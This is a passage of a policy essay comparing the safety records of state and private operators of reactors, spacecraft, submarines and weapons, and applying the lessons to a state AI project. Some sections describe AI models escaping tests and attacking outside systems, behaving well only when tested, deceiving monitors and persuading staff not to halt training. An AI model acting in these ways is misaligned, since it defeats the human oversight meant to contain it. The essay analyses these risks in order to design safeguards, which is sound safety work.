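Fees also give the state less power over AI companies than over a plant contractor. Rockwell's profit from Rocky Flats came entirely from the state. In 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic at most $200 million, about 2% of what the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Losing part of such a contract would hardly change the company's behaviour. The state would have much more leverage if it supplied most of the company's income or computing power, but it would then depend on the company too. Only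 a few firms can train frontier models, and replacing one in the middle of a race would take months.

In the Boeing case, headquarters cut Rockwell's fee in response to the raid, but lost in court because the contract gave that decision to a local manager who was also responsible for the plant. To avoid this, a contract for a frontier model could name, before training begins, an official outside the programme with the power to withhold the fee.

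## Do state or private operators have more accidents?

To compare safety records fairly, researchers need public and private operators that do the same work under the same rules. American power plants, hospitals and water utilities nearly meet this standard, because federal environmental law applies to them whoever owns them. Reactors and spacecraft are more like frontier AI in the harm they can do, but they have had so few disasters that one more could change which kind of owner looks safer.

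### Who breaks environmental law more often?

In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities under two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 of 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these. They adjusted for differences such as facility size, earlier violations, local poverty and which state the facility was in.

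| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Any air-pollution violation during the year | 9% more likely |
| High-priority air-pollution violation | 20% more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more |
| Fine after an air-pollution violation | About 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely, but not statistically significant |

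The absolute differences are small. About 11% of the plants and hospitals broke air-pollution rules in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to what public and private managers each stand to lose. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for it. A regulator can threaten to close a private firm, but it can't credibly threaten to close a city's only water supply, and the public it is supposed to protect would pay any fine. Public agencies also have allies in government. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) lost in court over a dam that violated the Endangered Species Act, then won an exemption from Congress.

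The study offers little evidence about national governments, since only 15 of the power plants were federal. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large facility under the Clean Air Act, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study by Wallsten and Kosec found little difference between public and private water systems, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its results broadly agree with theirs. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky calls privatisation "not the only solution". The alternatives include stronger incentives and more help for public agencies.

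### Did competition make reactors less safe?

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

The new owners did run the reactors more. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) studied 40 years of reactor records and found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time shut down. Picker (2011), summarising their work in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts the profit from one more hour of operation at about $120,000. At that rate, a 30-day shutdown would cost the owner about $86 million. Before the sales, customers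 had paid most of that cost through their bills.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that companies bought with the change over the same period at those that stayed with their utilities. This difference-in-differences design removes any trend that affected all reactors alike. She found fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions at the reactors that were sold, and lower radiation doses to workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

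Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods, they found a much smaller improvement than Hausman had, and it was not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. The evidence suggests that competition did not visibly harm safety and may have helped slightly.

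Hausman suggests that operating safely was also profitable, because an accident could stop a plant from earning. She adds that this depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. She could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, only smaller events that are probably correlated with it.

Her study also does not compare state and private ownership. Most of the sellers were investor-owned utilities whose prices the government regulated, so the sales mainly changed how much the owners gained by keeping a reactor running. The results therefore suggest that market pressure need not make companies careless while a regulator can stop the work.

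The TVA offers a more direct comparison because it is a federal corporation whose reactors have the same regulator as private ones. In 1975 a worker at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and accidentally set fire to cables that controlled much of the safety equipment. In 1985 the TVA shut all five of its working reactors over safety problems, and one of them did not restart until 2007. Private owners have had serious lapses too. In 2001 the company that ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio persuaded the regulator to let it postpone an inspection for several weeks. The inspection found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure.

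Regulatory scrutiny may affect a plant's safety more than who owns it. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that American reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events, after adjusting for many other differences. The longer reviews may not be why these reactors had fewer events, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that regulatory delay only wastes time.

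### What a short safety record can prove

States have a longer record in spaceflight than private companies do. The table counts flights launched with people aboard through November 2026. The suborbital flights are those by Blue Origin, Virgin Galactic and Scaled Composites that went above 50 miles, where space begins under the American definition.

| Spacecraft | Operator | Crewed flights | Fatal losses | Loss rate | 95% confidence interval |
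|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | NASA and contractors | 135 | 2 | 1.5% | 0.2% to 5.2% |
| Soyuz | Soviet, later Russian, state | 154 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.2% to 4.6% |
| Crew Dragon | SpaceX | 21 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| Private suborbital craft | Three companies | 32 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 11% |

A confidence interval gives the range of true risks that fit the record reasonably well. Suppose every Shuttle flight had the same chance p of killing its crew. The upper limit is the p at which two or fewer losses in 135 flights would have had only a 2.5% chance:

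(1 − p)¹³⁵ + 135p(1 − p)¹³⁴ + 9,045p²(1 − p)¹³³ = 0.025.

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two losses, and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 5.2%. The lower limit, about 0.2%, is the p at which two or more losses would have had only a 2.5% chance. The Shuttle's true risk per flight could therefore have been anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, so the gap between it and Soyuz is too small to show which was safer.

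For a spacecraft that has never lost a crew, the upper limit on the risk per flight is found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, where p is the chance of losing the crew on a flight and n is the number of flights. For Crew Dragon, with 21 flights, the limit is 16%. Its latest crewed flight, Crew-13, launched on 1 October 2026 (Low, 2026, *NASA’s SpaceX Crew-13 Launches to International Space Station*).

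Crew Dragon's risk of loss per flight is probably much lower than 16%, but it has flown too few times to show this. A spacecraft as dangerous as the Shuttle would have a 73% chance of completing 21 flights without a loss. The Shuttle itself completed 24 before the *Challenger* accident, three more than Crew Dragon has so far. Crew Dragon would need 248 flights without a loss to bring the upper limit on its loss rate below the Shuttle's average rate, which would take until the 2090s at its pace since 2020.

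Any judgment of Crew Dragon's safety must therefore rest mostly on evidence from before its flights. NASA required SpaceX to design for a risk of no more than about 1 in 270. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that Crew Dragon met this target or was as dangerous as the Shuttle should, after 21 safe flights, be only 56% confident that it met the target. Engineering tests should change that person's estimate much more than the flights do. For a technology that has gone five years without a catastrophe, the same formula gives an upper limit of 52% on the yearly risk of one, so the short history of frontier AI is very weak evidence that its developers are careful enough.

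Even a short record can refute an extreme claim. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Two Shuttles were lost in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

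It is also wrong to assume that the risk was constant. In 2011 NASA estimated that the risk of losing the crew was about 1 in 9 on the first Shuttle flights and about 1 in 90 on the last. If so, NASA was lucky to complete 24 flights before losing a crew, and its managers mistook that luck for evidence of safety.

The accident rate also depends on which flights are counted. In 2014 Virgin Galactic's first SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight, killing one of its pilots. The table excludes this flight because it was not meant to reach space. Counting all 19 powered flights of that design would give one fatal loss, a rate of 5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 26%.

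### How schedules shaped the Shuttle accidents

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. Morton Thiokol, a private company, made the rockets. The night before, its engineers had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was much colder. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew it over their engineers' objections.

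The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised NASA's schedule. NASA had sold the Shuttle to Congress as a cheap and frequent service and was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, although it managed only nine in 1985. Crews were running short of training time, and technicians took parts from one Shuttle to fit them to another. NASA had no shareholders, but the flight rate it had promised its funders and the commercial satellites it had to launch pushed it to hurry, as sales targets might push a company.

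*Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, also killing seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch and made a hole. Foam had struck Shuttles many times without disaster, so managers had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers asked for military images of the wing, but managers cancelled the request.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that schedule pressure had influenced managers in this accident too. NASA had promised to finish the American core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. The Board concluded that NASA's organisational habits contributed to the accident as much as the foam did. NASA's safety staff depended on the Shuttle programme for funding, so they were poorly placed to challenge it. The Board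 recommended an engineering authority that the programme did not control.

NASA was not racing anyone when it had its fatal shuttle accidents in 1986 and 2003, but it was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon in 1967, when the race produced two fatal accidents within three months. In January, three American astronauts died when fire swept through their Apollo capsule during a launch-pad rehearsal. NASA had filled the capsule with pure oxygen at high pressure and left flammable material inside. In April, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, although none of the new spacecraft's uncrewed tests had fully succeeded. Its parachute failed and he died on landing.

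Both countries then stopped flying crews for about a year and a half to fix their spacecraft, although each still wanted to reach the Moon first. This is some of the best evidence that racing states can accept delay. But each stopped only after people had died, and both accidents were very public. NASA also had time to spare, since it still met President Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon by the end of 1969.

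### Who was responsible for Starliner?

Boeing built the Starliner capsule under a fixed-price contract with NASA to carry astronauts to the space station. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, it leaked helium and several thrusters failed as it approached the station. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the two astronauts home safely. NASA disagreed, brought it back empty in September and returned the crew on a SpaceX Crew Dragon in March 2025. Starliner landed safely, so the caution may have been unnecessary, but one landing can't settle that.

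NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed faulty hardware, incomplete testing and poor decisions by leaders at Boeing and NASA. Earlier uncrewed flights also had thruster problems, which neither organisation had fully explained before putting people aboard. Jared Isaacman, who ran NASA by then, said the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had influenced its engineering decisions.

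A count of private accidents would attribute the Starliner accident to Boeing, even though NASA had written the requirements, approved the flight and allowed Boeing to do much of the detailed checking. NASA also had its own reasons for wanting the capsule to succeed. Boeing had already lost more than $1 billion on the contract and would have had to pay for each further test itself.

Crew Dragon is a hybrid of the same kind, since NASA pays for most of its flights and certifies it as safe for astronauts. Origo's *Sikeresen fellőtték a SpaceX újabb űrhajóját, négy űrhajós tart a Nemzetközi Űrállomásra* (2026) reported that NASA and SpaceX postponed Crew-13 from mid-September after they found a leak of oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn, on the capsule in August. They had good reason to be cautious, because a similar leak had blown up an empty Crew Dragon in a ground test in 2019.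 The delay lasted only weeks, so it is weak evidence of how either would act if waiting were expensive.

### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Two of the three best-known accidents in civilian nuclear power happened at privately owned reactors, and the third happened at a Soviet state-owned one. The three accidents released amounts of radioactive iodine that differed enormously.

| Accident | Owner | Regulator | Iodine-131 released, in terabecquerels |
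|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private utility | Independent federal commission | About 0.6 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet state | State committee, separate from the weapons ministry only since 1984 | About 1,760,000 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Private utility | Agency within the ministry that promoted nuclear power | 100,000 to 500,000 |

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, so about half of the core melted. The same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier, and operators there had made a similar mistake but caught it in time. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer had urged the company to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. The American industry was private and mostly open, but it failed to pass on this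 lesson, much as the secretive Soviet ministries failed to pass on what they learned at Leningrad.

Dubin and Rothwell point out in *Preparing for the Improbable* that the Three Mile Island accident cost the reactor's owner more than it cost the public, whereas the damage outside Chernobyl was enormous. A thick containment building kept almost all the radioactive iodine inside at Three Mile Island, but Chernobyl's reactor had no such building. American regulators had insisted on containment, so the difference reflects regulation and design at least as much as ownership.

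The Fukushima nuclear disaster shows that private ownership does little for safety if the regulator is weak. In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, which was protected against one of about 6 metres. TEPCO ordered more study instead of building defences. The tsunami of March 2011 cut off power to the reactors' cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. An inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulator and the government.

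Another private company, Tohoku Electric, owned the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake. It had built Onagawa on higher ground, and the reactors shut down safely. The two companies faced the same regulator and similar commercial pressures, so something else must have caused their different choices. TEPCO could not pay for the damage, and the Japanese state took control of the company in 2012.

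### Why the counts mislead

Two private accidents and one state accident can't be meaningfully compared without knowing how long each side ran its reactors. Even when that is known, there are usually too few accidents to tell which side is safer. American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) with one major meltdown. The French state has long controlled EDF, which owns all of France's present reactors. These have run for more than 2,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, although fuel partly melted in older French reactors of another type in 1969 and 1980. If France's present reactors had carried the American risk of 1 in 4,500 a year, they would still have had a 64% chance of no meltdown in 2,000 reactor-years. So the French record doesn't show that a state operator is safer, but it does count against the idea that state ownership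 leads to disasters like Chernobyl.

Counting minor incidents gives larger numbers but depends on honest reporting. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear* explains that French nuclear plant managers must declare safety incidents to the regulator but may have reasons not to report them, such as when their pay depends on their record. Bizet (2017) found that monitoring by local groups made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not change how carefully they ran the plants. A plant with more observers can therefore report more incidents than an equally safe plant with fewer. Similarly, a secret state project could have the cleanest public record because nobody outside could check it.

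Regulators also treat the spacecraft in the table differently. NASA inspects and certifies Crew Dragon when NASA astronauts fly on it. But Congress has barred the Federal Aviation Administration until 2028 from writing most rules to protect paying passengers in space, who sign a form accepting the risk. The private suborbital record therefore comes closer to showing how safely companies operate without a safety regulator, but 32 flights are too few to learn much from.

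In the cases with enough data to compare, an outside regulator oversaw both public and private owners. Under those conditions, public owners broke routine environmental rules somewhat more often and paid fines less often, and competition did not noticeably harm the safety of American reactors. Hausman's explanation for the reactor result requires someone who can shut an unsafe plant and make its owner lose money. Nobody would have that power in a state-led AI race exempt from safety law, and hardly anyone would in a corporate race under weak rules, so neither result can be applied to either race.

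## Can military safety engineering discipline a state AI project?

Armed forces have worked with explosives, reactors and nuclear warheads for decades, and have developed formal methods for preventing accidents with them. These methods work best on machines whose parts fail at measurable rates and whose correct behaviour engineers can write down, which is not true of frontier models. But the strictest military programmes also relied on an official outside the programme who could refuse to let it proceed, and a state AI project could copy this more easily than the engineering methods.

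### How the Pentagon rates a hazard

The main American standard is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). It defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage, and risk as a combination of how bad that event would be and how likely it is.

Engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the software and the way people will use the system, and record them where both the contractor and the government can see them. They then rate each hazard's severity and probability. The top severity category, "catastrophic", starts at one death or a loss of $10 million. A matrix turns the two ratings into a risk level. For catastrophic hazards, using the example probabilities in the standard's appendix, it gives:

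| Probability level | Chance of an accident | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Below 1 in 1 million | Medium |
| Eliminated | None | Eliminated |

Engineers must then try to reduce the risk in a fixed order of preference. The best option is to design the system without the hazard. If that is not feasible, they alter the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, then add devices that interrupt an accident, then add warnings. Procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and engineers should avoid relying on these alone against a catastrophic hazard. Chernobyl's limit on the reactivity margin was a procedure that guarded against a danger a better reactor design would have removed.

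A named authority must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under Pentagon rules, only a service's top acquisition official can accept a high risk, while the programme manager can accept medium and low ones. A representative of the people who will use the system must also agree to any high or serious risk. But the person who accepts a risk need not be independent. Rules from the Department of the Air Force (2026) let the commander of the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, which tests aircraft and missiles, approve a high risk without consulting anyone outside the complex. The commander need only notify higher safety offices within five working days afterwards.

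The standard sets no maximum acceptable risk, and it tells engineers to reduce risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. A racing project could therefore follow every step and still go ahead with a high risk, as long as a sufficiently senior official approved it.

### An escaping model in the matrix

Suppose a state project is training a model to use computers, and the hazard is that the model breaks out of a test and attacks outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The severity is easy to rate, because such an attack could plausibly cost $10 million, which is enough to count as "catastrophic". But that category has no upper limit, so a $10 million attack gets the same rating as one that kills a million people.

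The probability is much harder to rate. If the project has completed 1,000 test runs without an escape, the formula used above for spacecraft gives an upper limit of 0.37% per run. That falls in the "occasional" band, so the risk is high. The project would need about 3,700 runs without an escape to bring the limit down to "remote", and about 3.7 million to reach "improbable". The "remote" band is also so wide that the matrix rates an escape risk of 1 in 1,100 per run and one of 1 in 900,000 both as serious. For a project that does 100 runs a year, the first is almost a 9% yearly chance of an escape and the second is about 0.01%.

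Even millions of safe runs might prove little, because the formula assumes that every run carries the same risk. Each new model differs from the last, and a model that can detect a test may behave well only during tests. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, concludes that classical probabilistic risk assessment fits AI poorly without significant adaptation. Reactor engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable rate for how often a model will deceive its monitors. The paper describes an alternative that sorts risks into broad bands and documents the assumptions behind them, which avoids false precision but doesn't supply the missing data.

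Ordinary software has no random failure rate either. As *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains, software engineers instead use more rigorous methods as the danger grows. Under MIL-STD-882E, the amount of checking depends on how severe the hazard is and how much the software controls without human help. A program that could kill someone while acting on its own needs the most checking, including analysis of its requirements, design and code.

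Engineers can trace an autopilot requirement, such as a minimum altitude, to the code that enforces it, but nobody can trace a requirement through a frontier model's weights. Nobody has a complete specification of what the model should do, either. For example, "do not escape" does not settle whether the model may send instructions to another computer through a website it has permission to use. The project therefore could not finish the required analysis. Because the standard counts insufficient evidence as a risk in itself, an honest assessment would rate the risk as high, and a senior official would have to decide whether to accept a risk that nobody could measure.

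The standard's appendix also offers a way to rate software risk without a probability, by counting the independent safeguards that would still prevent a catastrophe after a fault. The risk is high if none remain, serious if one does, medium with two and low with three. An AI project's safeguards could include disconnecting its computers from the internet, restricting the model's tools and having a person approve every file that leaves the building. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists similar methods that need no probabilities, such as dividing a system into compartments and designing it to fail safely. But the safeguards may not be independent, because a capable model might find one flaw that defeats several at once.

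The Department of Defense's engineering office says it is "imperative" to develop system safety further so that it can deal with autonomy and AI. The department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has no specific guidance on machine learning, and the Air Force was still using it in May 2026.

### Why SUBSAFE was strict

On 10 April 1963 the American submarine *Thresher* sank off Cape Cod with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which disabled electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine to the surface.

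During *Thresher*'s last maintenance, shipyard workers used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints and found 14% substandard. They tested only as many as they could without delaying the ship. If the sample was typical, more than 400 joints were substandard when the ship sailed.

The Navy limited how deep its submarines could dive while it investigated, and started the SUBSAFE programme that December. The programme's only purpose is to keep seawater out and to make sure a submarine can surface if some gets in. For every part that matters to this purpose, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning records of observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. A valve without the right records does not pass, even if it seems to work. Anyone who later opens a certified system must document the work and have the system certified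 again.

SUBSAFE also divides authority. The programme manager controls the money and the schedule, but a separate technical authority sets the requirements, and only that authority can approve an exception. A third office checks safety and quality. All three must agree before the Navy certifies a submarine, so a manager who is behind schedule cannot waive a requirement to catch up. The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident cited this arrangement as an example for NASA.

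From 1915 to 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified, because the Navy had postponed part of the work to get it back to sea sooner. The cause of the sinking is still disputed. No certified submarine has sunk. Better designs probably explain some of the improvement, but this record is still the best evidence that a state can be strict about safety during an arms race. The Navy accepted shallower dives and extra work while it was competing with the Soviet Union, but only after *Thresher* was lost with its crew.

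The system still depends on honest records. Between 1985 and 2017, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a private foundry in Washington state, falsified test results for more than 240 batches of steel for submarine hulls without Navy inspectors noticing. She told investigators she thought it was "stupid" to test the steel at −100°F, as the Navy required. Like Chernobyl's operators, she broke a rule whose purpose she didn't appreciate.

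An AI project could adopt SUBSAFE's division of authority immediately. Evidence that a model is safe would be harder to produce than evidence that a pipe joint is sound, because engineers know what a sound joint is and the joint does not behave differently during an inspection. The project might do better to start by inspecting the containment around the model. Inspectors can verify that a building has no outside network connection, or that a switch cuts the power, without understanding what the model has learned.

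### Naval Reactors

The Navy's nuclear propulsion office, Naval Reactors, controls its reactors from design to disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme from the late 1940s until 1982 and personally interviewed the officers who would operate the reactors. The programme reports more than 7,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record is compatible with an accident risk as high as 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, so it doesn't prove that naval reactors are safer than American commercial ones.

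The Soviet navy is a more useful comparison because both navies were in the same race. Soviet builders rushed to finish the submarine K-19, and in 1961 its reactor lost cooling and eight men died of radiation within weeks. A reactor accident on K-27 killed nine in 1968, and an explosion during the refuelling of K-431 killed ten in 1985. State ownership and military rivalry can't explain the difference in the two navies' safety records, since both navies had them.

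Naval Reactors sets the safety rules for reactors that it also designs, whereas SUBSAFE separates the builder from the regulator. Its independence comes partly from the director's eight-year term, which is long enough that a director may still be in office when a bad decision causes trouble. The director also doesn't command the submarines, so has less to gain from sending one to sea early.

Rickover was conservative about technology too. After the sodium-cooled reactor on the submarine *Seawolf* had problems, he replaced it with the water-cooled type he already knew, which the Navy has kept improving ever since. An AI project could give its director a similarly long tenure, but if it stayed with a familiar kind of model for decades, it would fall too far behind to compete.

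### Numerical limits on nuclear accidents

In 1968 the Pentagon set numerical limits on the chance that a nuclear weapon would detonate by accident. The chance had to be below one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire.

Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, couldn't crash a million bombs to check their safety, so they relied on physics. They put the parts needed for detonation behind "strong links", which block electricity unless they receive a unique signal. They also added "weak links", which the weapon needs in order to work but which fail early in a fire. If the weak link fails before the strong link does, the bomb can't detonate. AI developers don't yet have a part that would reliably disable a model before its other safeguards failed.

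The limits came seven years after a near disaster. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. One went through most of the steps it would have in a real attack. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public did not see his assessment until 2013. The first bomb with the full set of new safety features entered service in 1977, but the military kept older weapons without them for years afterwards.

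The political scientist Scott Sagan studied such incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls, though he had expected the military's record to support the theory that well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology almost without accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

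Sagan found that secrecy and loyalty made it harder for the military to learn from these events. Units had reasons to hide mistakes that would embarrass their commanders, and classification kept other units from hearing about them. Investigators often blamed an individual without changing the system that had allowed the mistake. Military discipline can thus make people careful to follow a checklist but reluctant to report that it is wrong.

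No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, so the safeguards have worked so far. But Sagan found evidence that they came closer to failing than the official record suggested. Military secrecy would probably make it similarly hard for a state AI project to learn from its own close calls.

### Testing by people outside the programme

A weapon normally goes through two kinds of test. In developmental tests, the programme and its contractor check whether the weapon meets its specifications. In operational tests, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee operational tests. A major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon worked. The director can't veto production, but a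 bad report can be hard to ignore. In 1985 the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after it did badly in operational tests.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 government staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said the office duplicated other work and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Less than six months earlier, the Pentagon had issued a manual on operational tests of AI and autonomous systems. The law still required a report, but the office had far fewer people to check whether a programme's tests were realistic.

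Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the Pentagon was already departing from its own methods with AI. Its Task Force Lima, set up to assess generative AI, evaluated models' general capabilities instead of their fitness for a particular military task. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this to certifying a "generic" vehicle, whereas aviation regulators approve a specific design for specific conditions. They give the example of an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. A realistic test would probably have revealed both problems, which a general reasoning test would miss.

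Operational tests would also come too late to catch a model that escaped during training, so a state project would need independent testers from the first training run.

### The review for autonomous weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before use. One exemption covers weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks while a person supervises. The Pentagon must also test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, and retest them if software changes alter how they work.

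The 2023 version was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon cited it. But the Pentagon can change this policy without a vote in Congress, as long as it tells the armed services committees within 30 days. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

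The directive also leaves out much of what a frontier model would do. A program that recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon if the officer makes the decision, even if the officer almost always accepts the recommendation. The review does not cover a model in training that controls no weapon. The directive's most useful feature for a state AI project is that it requires approval before development begins, when stopping is easier than after years of work.

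### A design for a state AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safeguards for a government project without taking a position on whether such a project should exist. They are channels for urgent warnings, rules for pausing, a board with binding authority, internal audit and risk monitoring, a division for intelligence and crisis planning, research on verifying treaties, and a plan for using AI to automate research.

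Technical teams would report to the project's leaders regularly, each time computing power rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous capability on an agreed list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a system like CRITIC, which carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could also submit formal dissents through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve each one. This would address some of the fear of reporting that Sagan found.

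Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by contacting a designated colleague. That colleague would not interact with the model while on duty, so that the model could not talk them out of stopping the run. More senior people would have to approve longer pauses, and the board would have the final say.

False alarms might delay training less than a racing government would fear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people each have a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm on any day, and each alarm stops training for an hour. The project would lose an average of half an hour a day, or about 2% of its training time. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the power to stop training, but requiring senior approval after the first hour or so would limit the damage.

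The board would decide whether to proceed before training, after the first stage of training, before internal use, and before giving the model more access. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. A supermajority would have to agree, so if the board had five members and needed four votes, two doubters could stop the project. The night before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, the engineers who wanted to wait had to convince everyone else that launching was unsafe.

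Hastings-Woodhouse admits that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible before developers can train those models, so she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Her safeguards therefore depend on the government's willingness to stop for an unknown length of time. A single project would have no domestic rivals with looser limits, but she concedes that fear of adversaries might tempt it to accept some risk of catastrophe. To keep that fear realistic, she would separate the people who estimate China's progress from those who build the models, because the builders might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

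Congress would need to pass an act to make the board's decisions binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lacks that power, and the energy secretary can reject its recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president could appoint the proposed board's members with the Senate's consent, as for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of that commission's members, Christopher Hanson, without giving a public reason. If a president could dismiss the proposed board's members too, he or she could replace those who voted to pause, so the act would need to protect them from dismissal and the courts would need to uphold that protection.

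### Are AI's risk thresholds weaker?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have lowered the standard of safety by redefining safety terms. In older industries, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and a safety case then shows that a system stays within that limit. They say Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using the safety case to help set the limit. They also object that developers promise to prevent "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it or stating an acceptable probability.

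They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed a limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year, roughly the risk of everyday life. Some AI developers and strategists contemplate much greater risks. Katzke and Futerman described a state that accepts a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence to stop a rival. If losing control killed everyone and the danger were spread over ten years, each person's risk would be about 1% a year, or 100 times Starr's limit.

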